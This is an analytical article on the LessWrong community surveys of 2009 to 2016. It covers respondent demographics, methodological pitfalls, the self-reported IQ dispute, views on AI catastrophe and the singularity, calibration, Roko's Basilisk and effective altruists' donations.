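# The LessWrong community surveys, 2009 to 2016

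## What were the LessWrong surveys, and who answered them?

LessWrong is a web forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky started it in 2009. He also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog where he and Robin Hanson wrote. Hanson is an economics professor whose background, according to *How I’d Introduce LessWrong to an Outsider*, is in physics and AI. Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, the Sequences, became the forum's founding texts. His fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* brought in many of its later readers.

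Between 2009 and 2016, LessWrong readers filled in six long questionnaires about their age, work, politics, religion, love lives and IQ, and about what they expected to happen to humanity. Scott Alexander, a blogger who posted on the forum as Yvain, ran the first five. John David Pressman, whose username was ingres, ran the sixth.

### How the surveys ran

Alexander advertised the first survey on the forum in the spring of 2009, and 166 people answered. He warned readers of *Survey Results* that he was not a statistician, and some of the numbers were guesses at what people meant. For example, when people said they had read "most" or "a bit" of Overcoming Bias, he recorded 75% or 25%.

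The second survey opened in November 2011, and *2011 Survey Results* reports that 1,090 people answered in 33 days. In 2012, Alexander asked the forum for criticism and new questions before opening the survey for 23 days. He counted 1,195 responses in *2012 Survey Results* and estimated that ten more days would have raised the total to about 1,250, since only about five people a day were still answering. One reader missed the survey after putting it off because they understood that they had "about a month" to answer.

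The 2013 survey stayed open for 40 days and 1,636 people took it. Of these, 1,506 answered in the first 23 days, so the longer run does not fully explain the growth over 2012. In 2014 Alexander closed the survey after 27 days with 1,503 responses. Answers were then arriving at about ten a day, and in *2014 Survey Results* he calculated that another thirteen days at that rate would have matched the 2013 total. A collaborator, Ozy, did much of the number-crunching that year and had also helped in 2013.

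There seems to have been no survey in 2015, based on the list of past turnouts in *2023 Survey Results* by Screwtape (2024), who ran later surveys. The list gives 3,083 respondents for 2016, about 300 for 2017 and 61 for 2020.

The 2016 survey grew out of market research Pressman was doing for a planned website, FortForecast, meant for the sort of people who read LessWrong. An acquaintance named Eliot, who was working on a successor to the forum, suggested that Pressman run the LessWrong survey. Pressman took most of the questions from Alexander's 2014 questionnaire and added a large block of questions about what was wrong with LessWrong and what people would want from a replacement.

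Recruitment also changed in 2016, when the announcement asked readers to pass the survey on to friends who "still hang around in associated circles". The organisers wanted to measure what they called the diaspora, meaning the blogs, Tumblr and Facebook circles, subreddits and chat channels where LessWrong people also gathered. Two years earlier, Alexander had offered a separate but closely related survey, the *SSC Survey* (2014), to readers of his own blog, Slate Star Codex, who had not taken the LessWrong one. Turnout doubled between 2014 and 2016, but the two groups were recruited differently.

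The 2016 survey ran from 24 March to 1 May. The median respondent spent 40 minutes on it, according to Pressman's *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016). The mean was 102 minutes, probably because some people left the page open for hours or days.

### Who answered

The percentages in this table are the ones that Alexander and Pressman published. Dashes mark missing figures.

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
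|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 | 3,083 |
| Women | 3% | 8.4% | 10.1% | 9.8% | 11.9% | 16.2% |
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 28.1 |
| White (non-Hispanic from 2012) | 93.6% | 86% | 84.6% | 83.9% | 86.1% | 85.8% |
| United States | – | – | 54.9% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| Students | – | 43.1% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 36.8% | 31.4% |
| Practical computing | – | – | 29.0% | 30.9% | 31.7% | 30.5% |
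| Atheist, not spiritual | 81.7% | 73.5% | 74.3% | 71.1% | 70.1% | – |
| Libertarian | 45% | 32.3% | 30.3% | 26.7% | 25.2% | – |
| Liberal | 38.4% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 35.5% | 27.7% | – |
| Socialist (2014: social democratic) | 12.3% | 26.6% | 27.5% | 30.7% | 38.9% | – |
| Conservative | 4.3% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 4.5% | – |
| Consequentialist | 73.4% | 62.4% | 62% | 64.1% | 60.0% | – |

The typical respondent was a white American man in his mid-twenties who was a student or worked with computers. He was an atheist and a consequentialist, meaning that he judged acts by their results. This profile changed very little in seven years. The mean age stayed within a year of where it started, so new young readers must have kept arriving.

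Respondents' politics did change, with libertarians falling from the largest group in 2009 to a quarter of respondents by 2014. A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* analyzed 822 of that year's responses and found that libertarian views correlated with time in the community. The commenter guessed that this was because the forum's first readers had come from Overcoming Bias, a fairly libertarian blog. The 2014 jump in the socialist row came mostly from a change in wording. Alexander changed the label from "Socialist" to "Social Democratic" but kept the description, and the liberal share fell by about eight points as people switched. Liberals and socialists together made up 66% of respondents in 2013 and 67% in 2014.

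Pressman published the 2016 political results mostly as charts, but *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* has figures for American party registration. There were 358 registered Democrats and 72 registered Republicans, up from 221 and 55 in 2014. Only 26 people belonged to the Libertarian Party, the same number as in 2014.

How people found the forum also changed. The share of respondents who had been around since Overcoming Bias fell from 27.7% in 2011 to 14% in 2014, while the share who came through the Harry Potter story rose from 18% to 25.6%. About half of the 2014 respondents were lurkers, who read without posting. About 28% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and 7% learned from the survey that the Sequences existed.

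### Did wider recruitment raise the share of women?

Pressman noticed that the share of women had risen by more than four points since 2014, and suggested that the diaspora might have a higher share of women than LessWrong did. The 2016 data allow a rough test of this. Among people who said they were active on LessWrong or at its meetups, Pressman counted 425 men and 66 women, or 13.4% women. Subtracting them from the totals leaves 1,596 men and 327 women, or 17% women.

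Among respondents who answered male or female, the share of women was 12% in 2014 and 16.3% overall in 2016. If the 2016 survey had reached only the LessWrong and meetup crowd, the share would have risen by about one and a half points instead of more than four, so wider recruitment accounts for roughly two-thirds of the rise.

The two-thirds figure is shaky. The gap between the groups rests on 66 women, and a gap that size would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Only 1,950 people answered the question about communities, so the 17% group includes hundreds who skipped it and may well have been LessWrong regulars. The 13.4% group is also a poor match for the 2014 respondents, half of whom were lurkers. Pressman's first draft divided the number of women by the number of men instead of by all respondents, which would have raised the 13.4% to 15.5% and nearly closed the gap. Pressman's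 comment on the idea was "Well, maybe", which seems about right.

Wider recruitment cannot explain the earlier rise in the share of women, from 3% (five people) to nearly 12%, because Alexander was then recruiting mainly through the forum itself.

### Limits of the data

Respondents chose whether to take the surveys. This self-selection matters more here than in most polls because nobody had a list of LessWrong readers from which to draw a sample. Without such a list, nobody can calculate a response rate or a valid margin of error for readers in general.

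Alexander knew the survey missed people. In 2012, he had friends who had almost built their lives around the community but had not heard of the survey until he mentioned it. One spent her time in the chat channel, and another only went to meetups. The closest thing to an outside check came from Vladimir Nesov, a forum member who counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments. Only about 600 of the 2012 respondents had ever commented, so at least roughly 800 regular commenters had either left or not taken part.

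The respondents also changed from year to year. In 2013, 39% said they had taken an earlier survey, 48% said they had not, and the rest did not answer. Alexander estimated that the 2012 respondents consisted of 500 people who had taken the 2011 survey, 400 who had been around then but skipped it, and 300 newcomers. Turnover was highest among lurkers, three-quarters of whom had not taken the previous survey. Three-quarters of those who had written for Main, the forum's front section, had taken it. Results may therefore differ between two surveys because people changed their minds, or only because different people answered.

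Alexander took the stability of the answers as a sign that the surveys were picking up the community's prevailing opinion and not the quirks of one batch of volunteers. The 2011 sample was more than six times as large as the 2009 sample, yet most of the average beliefs had shifted by only a point or two. The mean probability that intelligent aliens live in our galaxy, for example, was 40.9% in 2009 and 41.2% in 2011. This is reasonable evidence that the results were stable, but it doesn't rule out a bias that stays the same every year, such as the absence of people who dislike long questionnaires.

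Some respondents gave joke answers, which can distort a mean far more than a median. In 2009, one person gave the year 100,000 for the singularity (the point at which machine intelligence is supposed to overtake ours). This answer alone raised the mean guess to the year 9899, while the median was 2067. In 2011, someone claimed to spend 40,579 minutes a day on LessWrong, although a day has only 1,440. Cleaning the data first makes the mean more useful, but it then depends on which answers the person cleaning the data removes. Questions with categories were affected too. Of the 156 people who chose "Other" as their gender in 2016, Pressman judged that between 90 and 96 had given a real answer. Many of the rest were men objecting to the question.

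Pressman also set traps, such as listing a community that did not exist yet, FortForecast, to catch people who tick every box. Four people claimed to be active there, and someone who looked at the data noticed that these four had together reported nearly every diagnosis in the psychiatric manual.

The least obvious problem with the results is that the organisers did not always base percentages on the same group when people skipped questions. In 2009, Alexander mostly used those who gave a readable answer. From 2011 to 2014, he generally used all respondents, including those who skipped the question. In 2016, for most questions, Pressman again used only those who answered.

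Whether non-answers are counted can reverse a trend. The share of consequentialists seems to fall from 73% in 2009 to 62% in 2011, but the 2009 figure is 94 of the 128 people who answered the question, while the 2011 figure includes non-answers. Counting all 166 respondents in 2009 gives 57%, so the share rises. Excluding non-answers in both years, it falls from 73% to 66%. The share of libertarians falls even when everyone is counted, since that lowers their 2009 figure from 45% to 37%, still above the 32% of 2011.

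The reported fall in students in 2016 looks like an outright mistake of this kind. Pressman noted a drop of 5.4 percentage points since 2014, to 31.4%. That figure is 968 students out of all 3,083 respondents, but only about 2,420 of them answered neighbouring questions such as country and sex. Dividing by 2,420 instead gives 40%, slightly more than in 2014. The two years are still not directly comparable, because the 2016 question seems to have let people tick more than one kind of work.

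### The IQ dispute

The argument over IQ involves nearly all of these problems. Respondents' reported IQs averaged 146 in 2009, 140 in 2011, 139 in 2012 and 138 in both 2013 and 2014. On the usual scale the population average is 100, and about one person in 175 reaches 138. Outsiders and some members thought the numbers were absurd.

Most people left the question blank. In 2012, 382 of the 1,195 respondents gave a score, and the 2009 mean was based on about 66 scores. So in 2012 Alexander added some checks by asking for scores on the SAT and ACT, the American college admission tests, and inviting people to take an online test of pattern puzzles at iqtest.dk.

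Scores on the online test were much lower, with a mean of 125.6 from 378 people. A reader who reanalysed the public data split the test takers by karma, the points that users award each other for posts and comments, and found a mean of 126.9 for those with positive karma and 124.4 for the rest. Those data included scores of 3 and 18, presumably typing errors, but dropping them raises the average by less than a point. A further reason to doubt the self-reports is that they hardly matched the same people's test scores. Among the 121 people who gave both, the correlation was 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. It was 0.45 for those with positive karma and slightly negative for those without.

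In *2012 Survey Results*, Alexander defended the self-reported IQs by arguing that the other measures supported them. The mean SAT score was 1,486 out of 1,600, equivalent to an IQ of about 144 according to a conversion website, and the mean ACT score converted to about 143. Self-reported IQ had a statistically significant correlation with SAT scores, but scores on the online IQ test did not. He trusted the online test least because people had complained that it behaved oddly, but noted that even on this test the average was 125 or more. He concluded that the true average was somewhere in the 130s.

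The best objection, raised by a commenter, is that the conversion from SAT scores to IQ holds only for tests taken before 1994, when the scoring changed. On the 2012 percentiles, a score of about 1,490 corresponds to the top 3% of test-takers and an IQ of 128. Three-quarters of the 2012 respondents were 31 or younger, so most of the Americans among them would have taken the later version. The ACT figure falls too, because Alexander had used the SAT to calculate it. With this correction, the admission tests agree with the online test and no longer support the self-reported IQs. Still, 128 could be somewhat low, since the SAT ranks people only against others who take it, most of whom are headed to college.

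Others suspected that people with unimpressive IQ scores had not reported them. A reader tested this by comparing the SAT and ACT scores of people who reported an IQ with those of people who didn't, and found no significant difference. This is some evidence against the suspicion, but it covers only people who reported SAT or ACT scores, and those were self-reported too. Some respondents also seem to have rounded their IQs or remembered them imprecisely. Among the lurkers, ten people reported an IQ of exactly 150, one reported 149 and two reported 151.

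The low correlation is weaker evidence against the reported scores than it seems, because two tests correlate less in a group where nearly everyone scores high. In 2013, self-reported IQ and SAT scores had a higher correlation, 0.37, among the 173 people who gave both. The people who answered these questions probably did have an average IQ between the mid-120s and the high 130s. Most of the apparent decline from 146 came between the first survey and the second, and the medians fell much less, from 141.5 in 2009 to 138 in 2012 and 139 in 2014.

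## What did respondents believe about AI risk and the singularity?

From 2011 to 2016, roughly one in six respondents chose "unfriendly AI" as the most likely cause of a global catastrophe this century, but more chose an engineered pandemic in every survey. "Unfriendly AI" was the surveys' term for an advanced AI whose goals lead it to harm humanity. The median respondent gave humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe. The median estimate for the date of the singularity was between 2067 and 2090, depending on the survey year.

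### Which catastrophe was likeliest?

*Survey Results*, which covers the 2009 survey, has no figures on types of catastrophe, but all the later surveys included a question about them. In 2012 Alexander asked which disaster was "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity before the year 2100", and Pressman used the same wording in 2016.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
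| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23% | 22.8% | 20.6% | 22.5% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% | 14.2% | 16.2% | 17.2% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 20.6% |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% | 15.3% | 14.5% | 16.0% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Asteroid strike | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
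| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| *Unfriendly AI, among people who chose one of these eight* | 18.3% | 14.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

These percentages are as published, except for the last row and one correction. *2011 Survey Results* lists environmental collapse at 12.3%, but 145 of 1,090 votes is 13.3%.

The last row is there because only Pressman's percentages exclude people who skipped the question. Excluding the 99 people who skipped it in 2013 raises that year's AI figure from 14.2% to 15.2%. When skipped answers are treated the same way in every year, AI's share was the same in 2014 and 2016, and slightly lower than in 2011. Pressman had reported a one-point gain between 2014 and 2016. The clearest change in 2016 was the rise of nuclear war, which overtook AI. Pressman wondered whether the new respondents or the geopolitical situation had caused this, but did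 not reach a conclusion.

The question asked about disasters that would kill 90% of humanity, not about extinction. In those years, such a disaster would have left about 700 million people alive, who might have rebuilt. One reader in 2012 pointed out that a catastrophe could kill 95% of people without ending humanity's long-term prospects, while another could kill 5% and ruin them for good. A second reader had chosen engineered pandemics but would have answered differently about existential risks, meaning threats of extinction or permanent ruin. The distinction probably matters most for AI. A virus would probably miss some isolated people, but a hostile AI could search for them, so AI might have ranked higher if the question had been about extinction.

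The deadline of 2100 also made some respondents less likely to choose AI. In the 2011, 2013 and 2014 surveys, at least a quarter of those who gave a date for the singularity put it in 2150 or later, so they had less reason to expect a disaster from very advanced AI this century.

The votes also don't show how likely people thought an AI catastrophe was. Someone who gave pandemics a 6% chance and AI 5% would have voted for pandemics, just like someone who thought AI was harmless. None of the six surveys produced a figure for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

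In the comments on *2014 Survey Results*, a reader complained that respondents had named pandemics their top worry three years running, yet the community had made almost no effort to prevent them. Others replied that the United States already spent around $6 billion a year on biosecurity, far more than anyone spent on AI risk, and that a typical LessWrong member could add little. So people could worry most about pandemics and still think, without contradiction, that AI deserved more of their own attention.

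The 2014 respondents mostly supported work on AI risk. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated MIRI's mission 3.9 on average, but its effectiveness 3.2.

### The chance of reaching 2100, and the date of the singularity

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no catastrophe by 2100 (median) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of no catastrophe by 2100 (mean) | 73.1% | 67.6% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 72.1% | 76.3% |
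| Singularity year (median) | 2067 | 2080 | – | 2089 | 2090 | 2080 |
| Years until then | 58 | 69 | – | 76 | 76 | 64 |

The dash marks a missing figure. The median estimate of the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is steady, but 80% is a round number and was the most common answer in 2016. The means moved by almost nine points. Individual answers also varied widely. In 2011, a quarter of respondents put the chance at 50% or less and another quarter at 90% or more.

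Only the median singularity dates are worth using, because joke answers kept distorting the means after 2009. In 2013, some people answered with strings of nines, and the mean year was about 167 billion. Alexander then removed past dates and anything longer than four digits, which lowered the mean to 2150 but moved the median only from 2090 to 2089. Pressman did not remove such answers in 2016 and got a mean of about 81 quadrillion. The published total and standard deviation are consistent with a single answer of 100 quintillion among 1,233 responses.

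The median dates leave out many people who doubted that the singularity would happen. Pressman asked by what year the singularity had a 50% chance of having happened, assuming it would happen at all, and told people who thought it too unlikely to leave the question blank. In 2014, 1,177 of the 1,503 respondents gave a date. The 2011 questionnaire had no clear instructions for people who didn't believe in the singularity, and Alexander listed this as something to fix.

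Respondents may also have had different events in mind when they thought of the singularity. In 2009, Alexander asked whether they agreed with Yudkowsky's version or Hanson's. Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself very quickly until it far surpassed everyone else, while Hanson expected a more gradual change across the economy, driven by software copies of human brains. Of the 114 people with an opinion, 85 sided with Yudkowsky and 29 with Hanson.

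Some readers in 2011 suspected that the catastrophe question had influenced the dates respondents gave for the singularity. It mentioned 2100 and came before the singularity question, so people might have started from that year and adjusted too little, an effect called anchoring. Alexander swapped the two questions after 104 responses and compared the answers before and after the swap. He found no significant difference, and the small difference that did appear was in the opposite direction from the one anchoring would cause.

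This is weak evidence because the t-test he used compares means, and Alexander himself called the mean useless for this question. Unless he removed the enormous answers first, the test had little chance of detecting an effect of ten or twenty years, especially with only about a hundred people in one group. The most common answer in 2016 was 2100, though people may have chosen it because it is a round number.

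Respondents expected AI to disrupt work well before any singularity. In 2016, Pressman asked when automation would make it hard for most people in the respondent's country to find a job, and the median answer was 2050. Pressman also asked what worried people most about the end of work. Of the four options, the most common fear was that the rich would keep everything, with 1,066 votes, and the least common was that machines would have no use for humans and would kill them or let them starve, with 416.

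### Did LessWrong make people more worried about AI?

The commenter who linked libertarian views to time in the community also looked at AI. They combined karma, time in the community, and how much of the Sequences a person had read into one score for how closely that person was tied to LessWrong. They then compared this score with the other answers of the same 822 people, leaving out those who had typed decimals instead of percentages.

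People with closer ties more often named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe. They were more likely to give a date for the singularity and, after the commenter capped the extreme dates, expected it sooner. They were also less confident that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe. Each of these differences would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, but the commenter didn't report how large they were.

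The 2014 results point the same way, although Alexander thought they didn't. He wrote that people who supported MIRI's mission also tended to accept other ideas from the Sequences, but "weirdly" seemed less inclined to believe in a global catastrophe. He seems to have read the catastrophe column backwards. Its mean was 72%, which matches the chance of *avoiding* a catastrophe in the other surveys, so its correlation of −0.17 with support for MIRI's mission means that supporters were slightly more pessimistic than others, as one would expect.

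Respondents who had read more of the Sequences worried more about AI. LessWrong may have persuaded them, since Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences partly to explain why AI could be dangerous. But people who already worried about AI also had more reason to read hundreds of his essays and stay on the forum, while people who found the idea silly could leave and never see a survey. Karma results are also hard to interpret, because users may have given more karma to people they agreed with.

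The commenter ruled out one simpler explanation, that the forum's first readers arrived with different beliefs. Dropping time in the community from the score removed the link with libertarian politics but not the links with AI and catastrophe. Persuasion or selection could still explain those links, and a single survey can't separate the two. That would require asking the same people before and after they read the Sequences, including those who then left. Readers discussed adding a question in 2012 about which beliefs the Sequences had changed, and one noted that it would miss everyone who had read them and left.

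In 2013, Alexander and Ozy found no interesting correlations between time in the community and people's other answers, and suggested that time on the forum had not changed anyone's views. The result is some evidence for this, but they correlated only the numerical answers, so they did not test how much of the Sequences people had read or which catastrophe they thought most likely.

### How far can the stated probabilities be trusted?

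The surveys also tested people's calibration with questions that had known answers. Well-calibrated people are right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure. Alexander asked respondents for a date or a fact, then for the probability that their answer was right or close enough.

| | Question | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | When did Edison patent the light bulb? | 27% | 30% |
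| 2011 | When did Newton publish the *Principia*? | 34% | 42% |
| 2012 | When was Thomas Bayes born? | 34% | 17% |
| 2014 | Ten general knowledge questions | 48% | 44% |

In the first two surveys respondents were slightly underconfident, and the group as a whole did extremely well. The median guess for the light bulb (1880) and the mean guess for Newton (1687) were both exactly the years Alexander was looking for. Some people may have looked up the light bulb, since several gave the exact year with 100% confidence. The 2011 results were worse at the extremes than on average. Of the people who were 100% sure about Newton, 28.6% were wrong, and of those who gave themselves no chance of being right, 16.7% were right.

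The results were much worse in 2012. People who were about 50% sure of their answer for Bayes's birth year were right only 17% of the time, which Alexander called "atrocious". He found that the about 210 people with at least two years in the community and 100 karma did no better.

Several readers objected that one question can't measure calibration, because nearly everyone will seem overconfident if it is harder than it looks and underconfident if it is easier. Bayes's birth year was a particularly misleading choice. His famous essay on probability came out after his death, when he would have been 62, so anyone who remembered its date and imagined a young author would guess much too late. He was born in 1701, and the median guess was 1780.

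The ten questions in the 2014 survey support this objection. Respondents gave themselves a 75% chance of knowing which Norse god was called the All-Father, and 87% correctly answered Odin. They gave themselves a 22% chance of naming the best-selling computer game, and only 7% got it right. Respondents would have seemed underconfident if the survey had asked only about Odin, and badly overconfident if it had asked only about the game.

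Alexander still called the 2014 results horrendous, because people were underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones. A reader who reanalysed 1,141 responses found only slight overconfidence, since people expected to get 4.79 of the ten questions right on average and got 4.40. Both descriptions are fair, because opposite errors cancel out in the average. The gap was 0.39 questions overall and 0.14 among the 127 people with at least 1,000 karma. This small advantage gives little reason to prefer the more pessimistic forecasts of people with closer ties to the site.

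So respondents were not wildly overconfident in general, but we can't infer much from this about their forecasts. People can learn from trivia questions how often their memory fails them, but nobody has had any practice at predicting the end of civilisation. Taking the median also doesn't help when a whole group makes the same mistake, as can be seen in the Bayes question. The 80% figure is best read as a record of how worried people were, because the surveys offered almost no way to check it as an estimate of the actual risk.

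### Roko's Basilisk

Roko's Basilisk is a thought experiment that the user Roko posted on LessWrong. In it, a powerful future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. According to the argument, merely hearing about the idea puts you at risk.

The 2016 survey included a whole section on Roko's Basilisk because Pressman thought one or two questions would leave too much room for speculation. Until then, nobody had good figures on how many LessWrong members believed in it, though outsiders often wrote as if they did. Of the 2,077 people who said whether they knew the thought experiment, 73% did. Among those who gave a view on the argument, 72% rejected it, 23% accepted it but thought its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 5.1% (75 people) called it correct.

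About a fifth of respondents (20.6%) had felt some anxiety about the Basilisk, and more than half of these said it was only because they worried about everything. When Pressman asked for the longest time they had spent worrying about it, 93 people, or 6% of those who answered, chose more than an hour, including four who chose "years". Pressman wrote that 93.8% of those who had worried did so for an hour at most, but this percentage includes people who had never worried, and without them it is 88%.

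Even the 5.1% may be too high. In most polls a few percent agree to something absurd, and Pressman regretted not asking whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus to see how many would say yes. Eight of the 75 believers had also said they had heard of the Basilisk but didn't know what it was. Some real believers may have hidden their view, but Pressman thought there were few, because only eight people skipped the section's opening question and then continued the survey.

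Critics had accused MIRI of profiting from fear of the Basilisk. Pressman found that people who called the argument correct, and people who had ever worried about it, were each about twice as likely as others to donate to MIRI. But those who called it correct gave $6,601 altogether, about 5% of the total, in proportion to their 5% share of respondents. Pressman also warned that one troll could distort the totals by inventing a plausible donation of, say, $50,000.

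Pressman favoured a more ordinary explanation for the link between worry and donations. People who can worry about the Basilisk probably also worry about AI risk in general, which is a reason to donate to an organisation that works on it. The survey can't test this explanation because it can't separate fear of the Basilisk from fear of AI, but it provides no good evidence that MIRI gained from the Basilisk.

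### Later surveys

Screwtape has since run more surveys. According to LessWrong's *Surveys*, the 2024 results came out in March 2025 and another survey opened that December. Members now seem to expect the singularity much sooner than the 2016 respondents did. In an informal poll of LessWrong users, the median dates were 2030 for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and 2040 for the singularity. The singularity date is forty years earlier than the 2016 median, but people who vote in a quick poll may differ from those who fill in a long questionnaire.

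## How many respondents were effective altruists, and did they give more?

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. Alexander first asked about it in 2013, when just over a third of those who answered called themselves effective altruists. By 2016 the share was 39%. On average, effective altruists reported giving between four and five times as much to charity as other respondents, though a few very large donations pulled the averages up.

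### How many were there?

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called themselves effective altruists | 468 | 422 | 665 |
| Said they were not | 883 | 758 | 1,030 |
| Effective altruists, among all respondents | 28.6% | 28.1% | 21.6% |
| Effective altruists, among those who answered | 34.6% | 35.8% | 39.2% |
| Took part in the EA community, among those who answered | – | 16.2% | 18.4% |

Pressman compared the share of effective altruists in 2016 (39.2%) with the share in 2014 (28.1%) and got a rise of 11 points, but warned that the 2014 percentages didn't add up to 100. They fell short because *2014 Survey Results* had, as usual, counted people who didn't answer the question in the total. Leaving them out in both years cuts the rise to 3.5 points, and two random samples from the same population would differ by that much about one time in seventeen. The same correction cuts the reported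 rise in community participation from 5.7 points to 2.2.

Even the smaller rise is doubtful, because 45% of the 2016 respondents left the question blank, compared with 21% in 2014. If people who cared about charity were more willing to answer questions about it, the 39% figure is too high.

Many more people approved of effective altruism than identified with it. Of the 1,701 people who gave an opinion in 2016, 79% were positive or mostly positive and 6% were negative or mostly negative. Only 314 people said they took part in the EA community, less than half the number who called themselves effective altruists. But 666 people said effective altruism had led them to make donations they wouldn't otherwise have made.

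### Did they give more?

In 2013, 412 effective altruists reported giving an average of $2,503 over the year, and 853 other respondents reported an average of $523. The gap was proportionally wider for donations to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning and had close ties to LessWrong. Effective altruists reported giving these two organisations $800 on average, and others reported giving them $53.

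Effective altruists also gave a larger share of their income, an average of 3.5% compared with 1% for other respondents. Alexander calculated this from the roughly 947 people who reported both their income and their donations, and thought this group was too self-selected to support strong conclusions about the community as a whole.

His post also contains an error about this group. It gives the number of people who donated nothing as 450 out of 1,265, and then as 602 out of 947. The 947 were all among the 1,265, so the two figures can't both be right, as a reader pointed out. Probably 602 is the number who *did* donate. That would leave 345 people who gave nothing, which is 36% of the 947, just as 450 is 36% of the 1,265.

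Giving may also have affected who called themselves effective altruists. One reader agreed with the movement's philosophy but decided not to claim the label after being reminded that they had given nothing that year. If others did the same, some of the gap comes from how people chose the label, not from the movement's effect on their giving.

Alexander also checked whether effective altruists were kinder in other ways. Among people who were allowed to give blood, 51% of effective altruists had done so, compared with 47% of the rest. The survey included a raffle in which people could either raise the prize for everyone or improve their own chance of winning a smaller one. Among effective altruists, 73% chose the unselfish option, compared with 70% of others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

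The donation gap was about as large in 2016. Pressman published average donations for four groups of respondents, and combining them gives an average of about $1,840 for effective altruists and $420 for others.

### Did the typical effective altruist give nothing?

In 2013 the mean donation among all respondents was $1,181, but the median was $50, so the mean is a poor guide to what a typical respondent gave. The blogger su3su2u1 used the survey to attack effective altruism in a Tumblr thread, *Portrait of EAs I know*. It described people who had spent several hundred hours in 2013 arguing about the best way to donate and had then given $200. When asked how many people this was based on, su3su2u1 admitted it was only a few, but added that the median effective altruist in the LessWrong survey had given $0.

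A student who ran an EA club replied that some of its members were in debt and skipping meals, so a small donation didn't show that someone was rich and selfish. Alexander offered himself as an example. He had given 10% of his salary, about $5,000 a year, since he began paid work as a trainee doctor, but five years earlier he would have written enthusiastically about effective altruism and reported donating $0.

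Gwern Branwen, a writer who often analyses public datasets, tested both claims in *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*. Branwen combined the two surveys and dropped 2014 respondents who had taken an earlier survey, leaving 2,253 people. The median donation was $100 for effective altruists and $42.50 for others, so the $0 figure was wrong. Nobody in the discussion that followed could find its source. One possibility is the published median for donations to MIRI and CFAR, which was $0 but covered all respondents.

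The next question was whether effective altruists gave more than other people of the same age and income. Branwen ran a regression on the natural logarithm of each person's donation, after adding $1 because zero has no logarithm. The coefficients were:

- 1.27 for calling oneself an effective altruist, which means giving about 3.5 times as much;
- 0.094 for each year of age, or about 10% more per year;
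- 0.32 for the logarithm of income, so that doubling someone's income raised their donation by about a quarter;
- 0.04 for taking part in the EA community, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This supports Alexander's point that people give more as they get older and richer. Effective altruists were also younger than the average respondent. Hurford, Reese and colleagues report in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* that effective altruists in the 2013 LessWrong survey had a mean age of 25.0 and that 46% were students. Among all 2013 respondents, the mean age was 27.4 and 40% were students.

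The estimate of 3.5 times is much less certain than it looks. The regression used only 347 people, all from 2014, because the software dropped everyone with a missing answer and the 2013 survey had no question about taking part in the community. Branwen also fitted a model to all 2,253 people, treating the two EA questions as rough measures of a single underlying commitment, and got a larger coefficient of about 1.8.

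In *LW survey*, a LessWrong discussion of the analysis, readers objected that adding $1 was arbitrary and that the choice could matter a lot when so many people had given nothing. One reader reran the larger model and found that adding $100 instead lowered the coefficient from 1.8 to 1.0, and adding $1,000 lowered it to 0.5, though it stayed highly significant. Another avoided the problem by plotting the donations in four age brackets. In every bracket, effective altruists were less likely to have given nothing, and their donations tended to be larger. We can therefore be fairly confident that they reported giving more than others of a similar age, but we can't be confident about how much more.

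Branwen's main reservation was that the surveys included hardly any older effective altruists. If a 20-year-old gives $60 instead of $20 because of the movement, but would have given $50,000 at 50 anyway, the movement has achieved little. Only a survey that followed the same people for decades could settle this.

Readers also disagreed about what would count as hypocrisy. Branwen argued for judging by total donations, since effective altruists themselves care about the total good done. A critic replied that, by this standard, a hundred effective altruists would be less hypocritical if one gave $1 million and the rest gave nothing than if each gave $100. The critic was right about hypocrisy, which depends on how individuals behave, but totals are the better measure of whether the movement helps anyone.

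### Where did the money go in 2016?

Pressman asked respondents how much they had given to particular charities over the past year. The donor counts below come from dividing each total by the published mean.

| | Total | Donors | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | $483,935 | 254 | $300 |
| GiveDirectly | $154,410 | 108 | $450 |
| MIRI | $141,793 | 100 | $100 |
| CFAR | $127,101 | 40 | $150 |
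| Animal rights charities | $83,130 | 76 | $154 |
| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative | $47,908 | 57 | $200 |
| Political campaigns | $38,444 | 105 | $50 |
| Deworm the World | $28,820 | 51 | $150 |
| Wikipedia | $12,766 | 240 | $20 |

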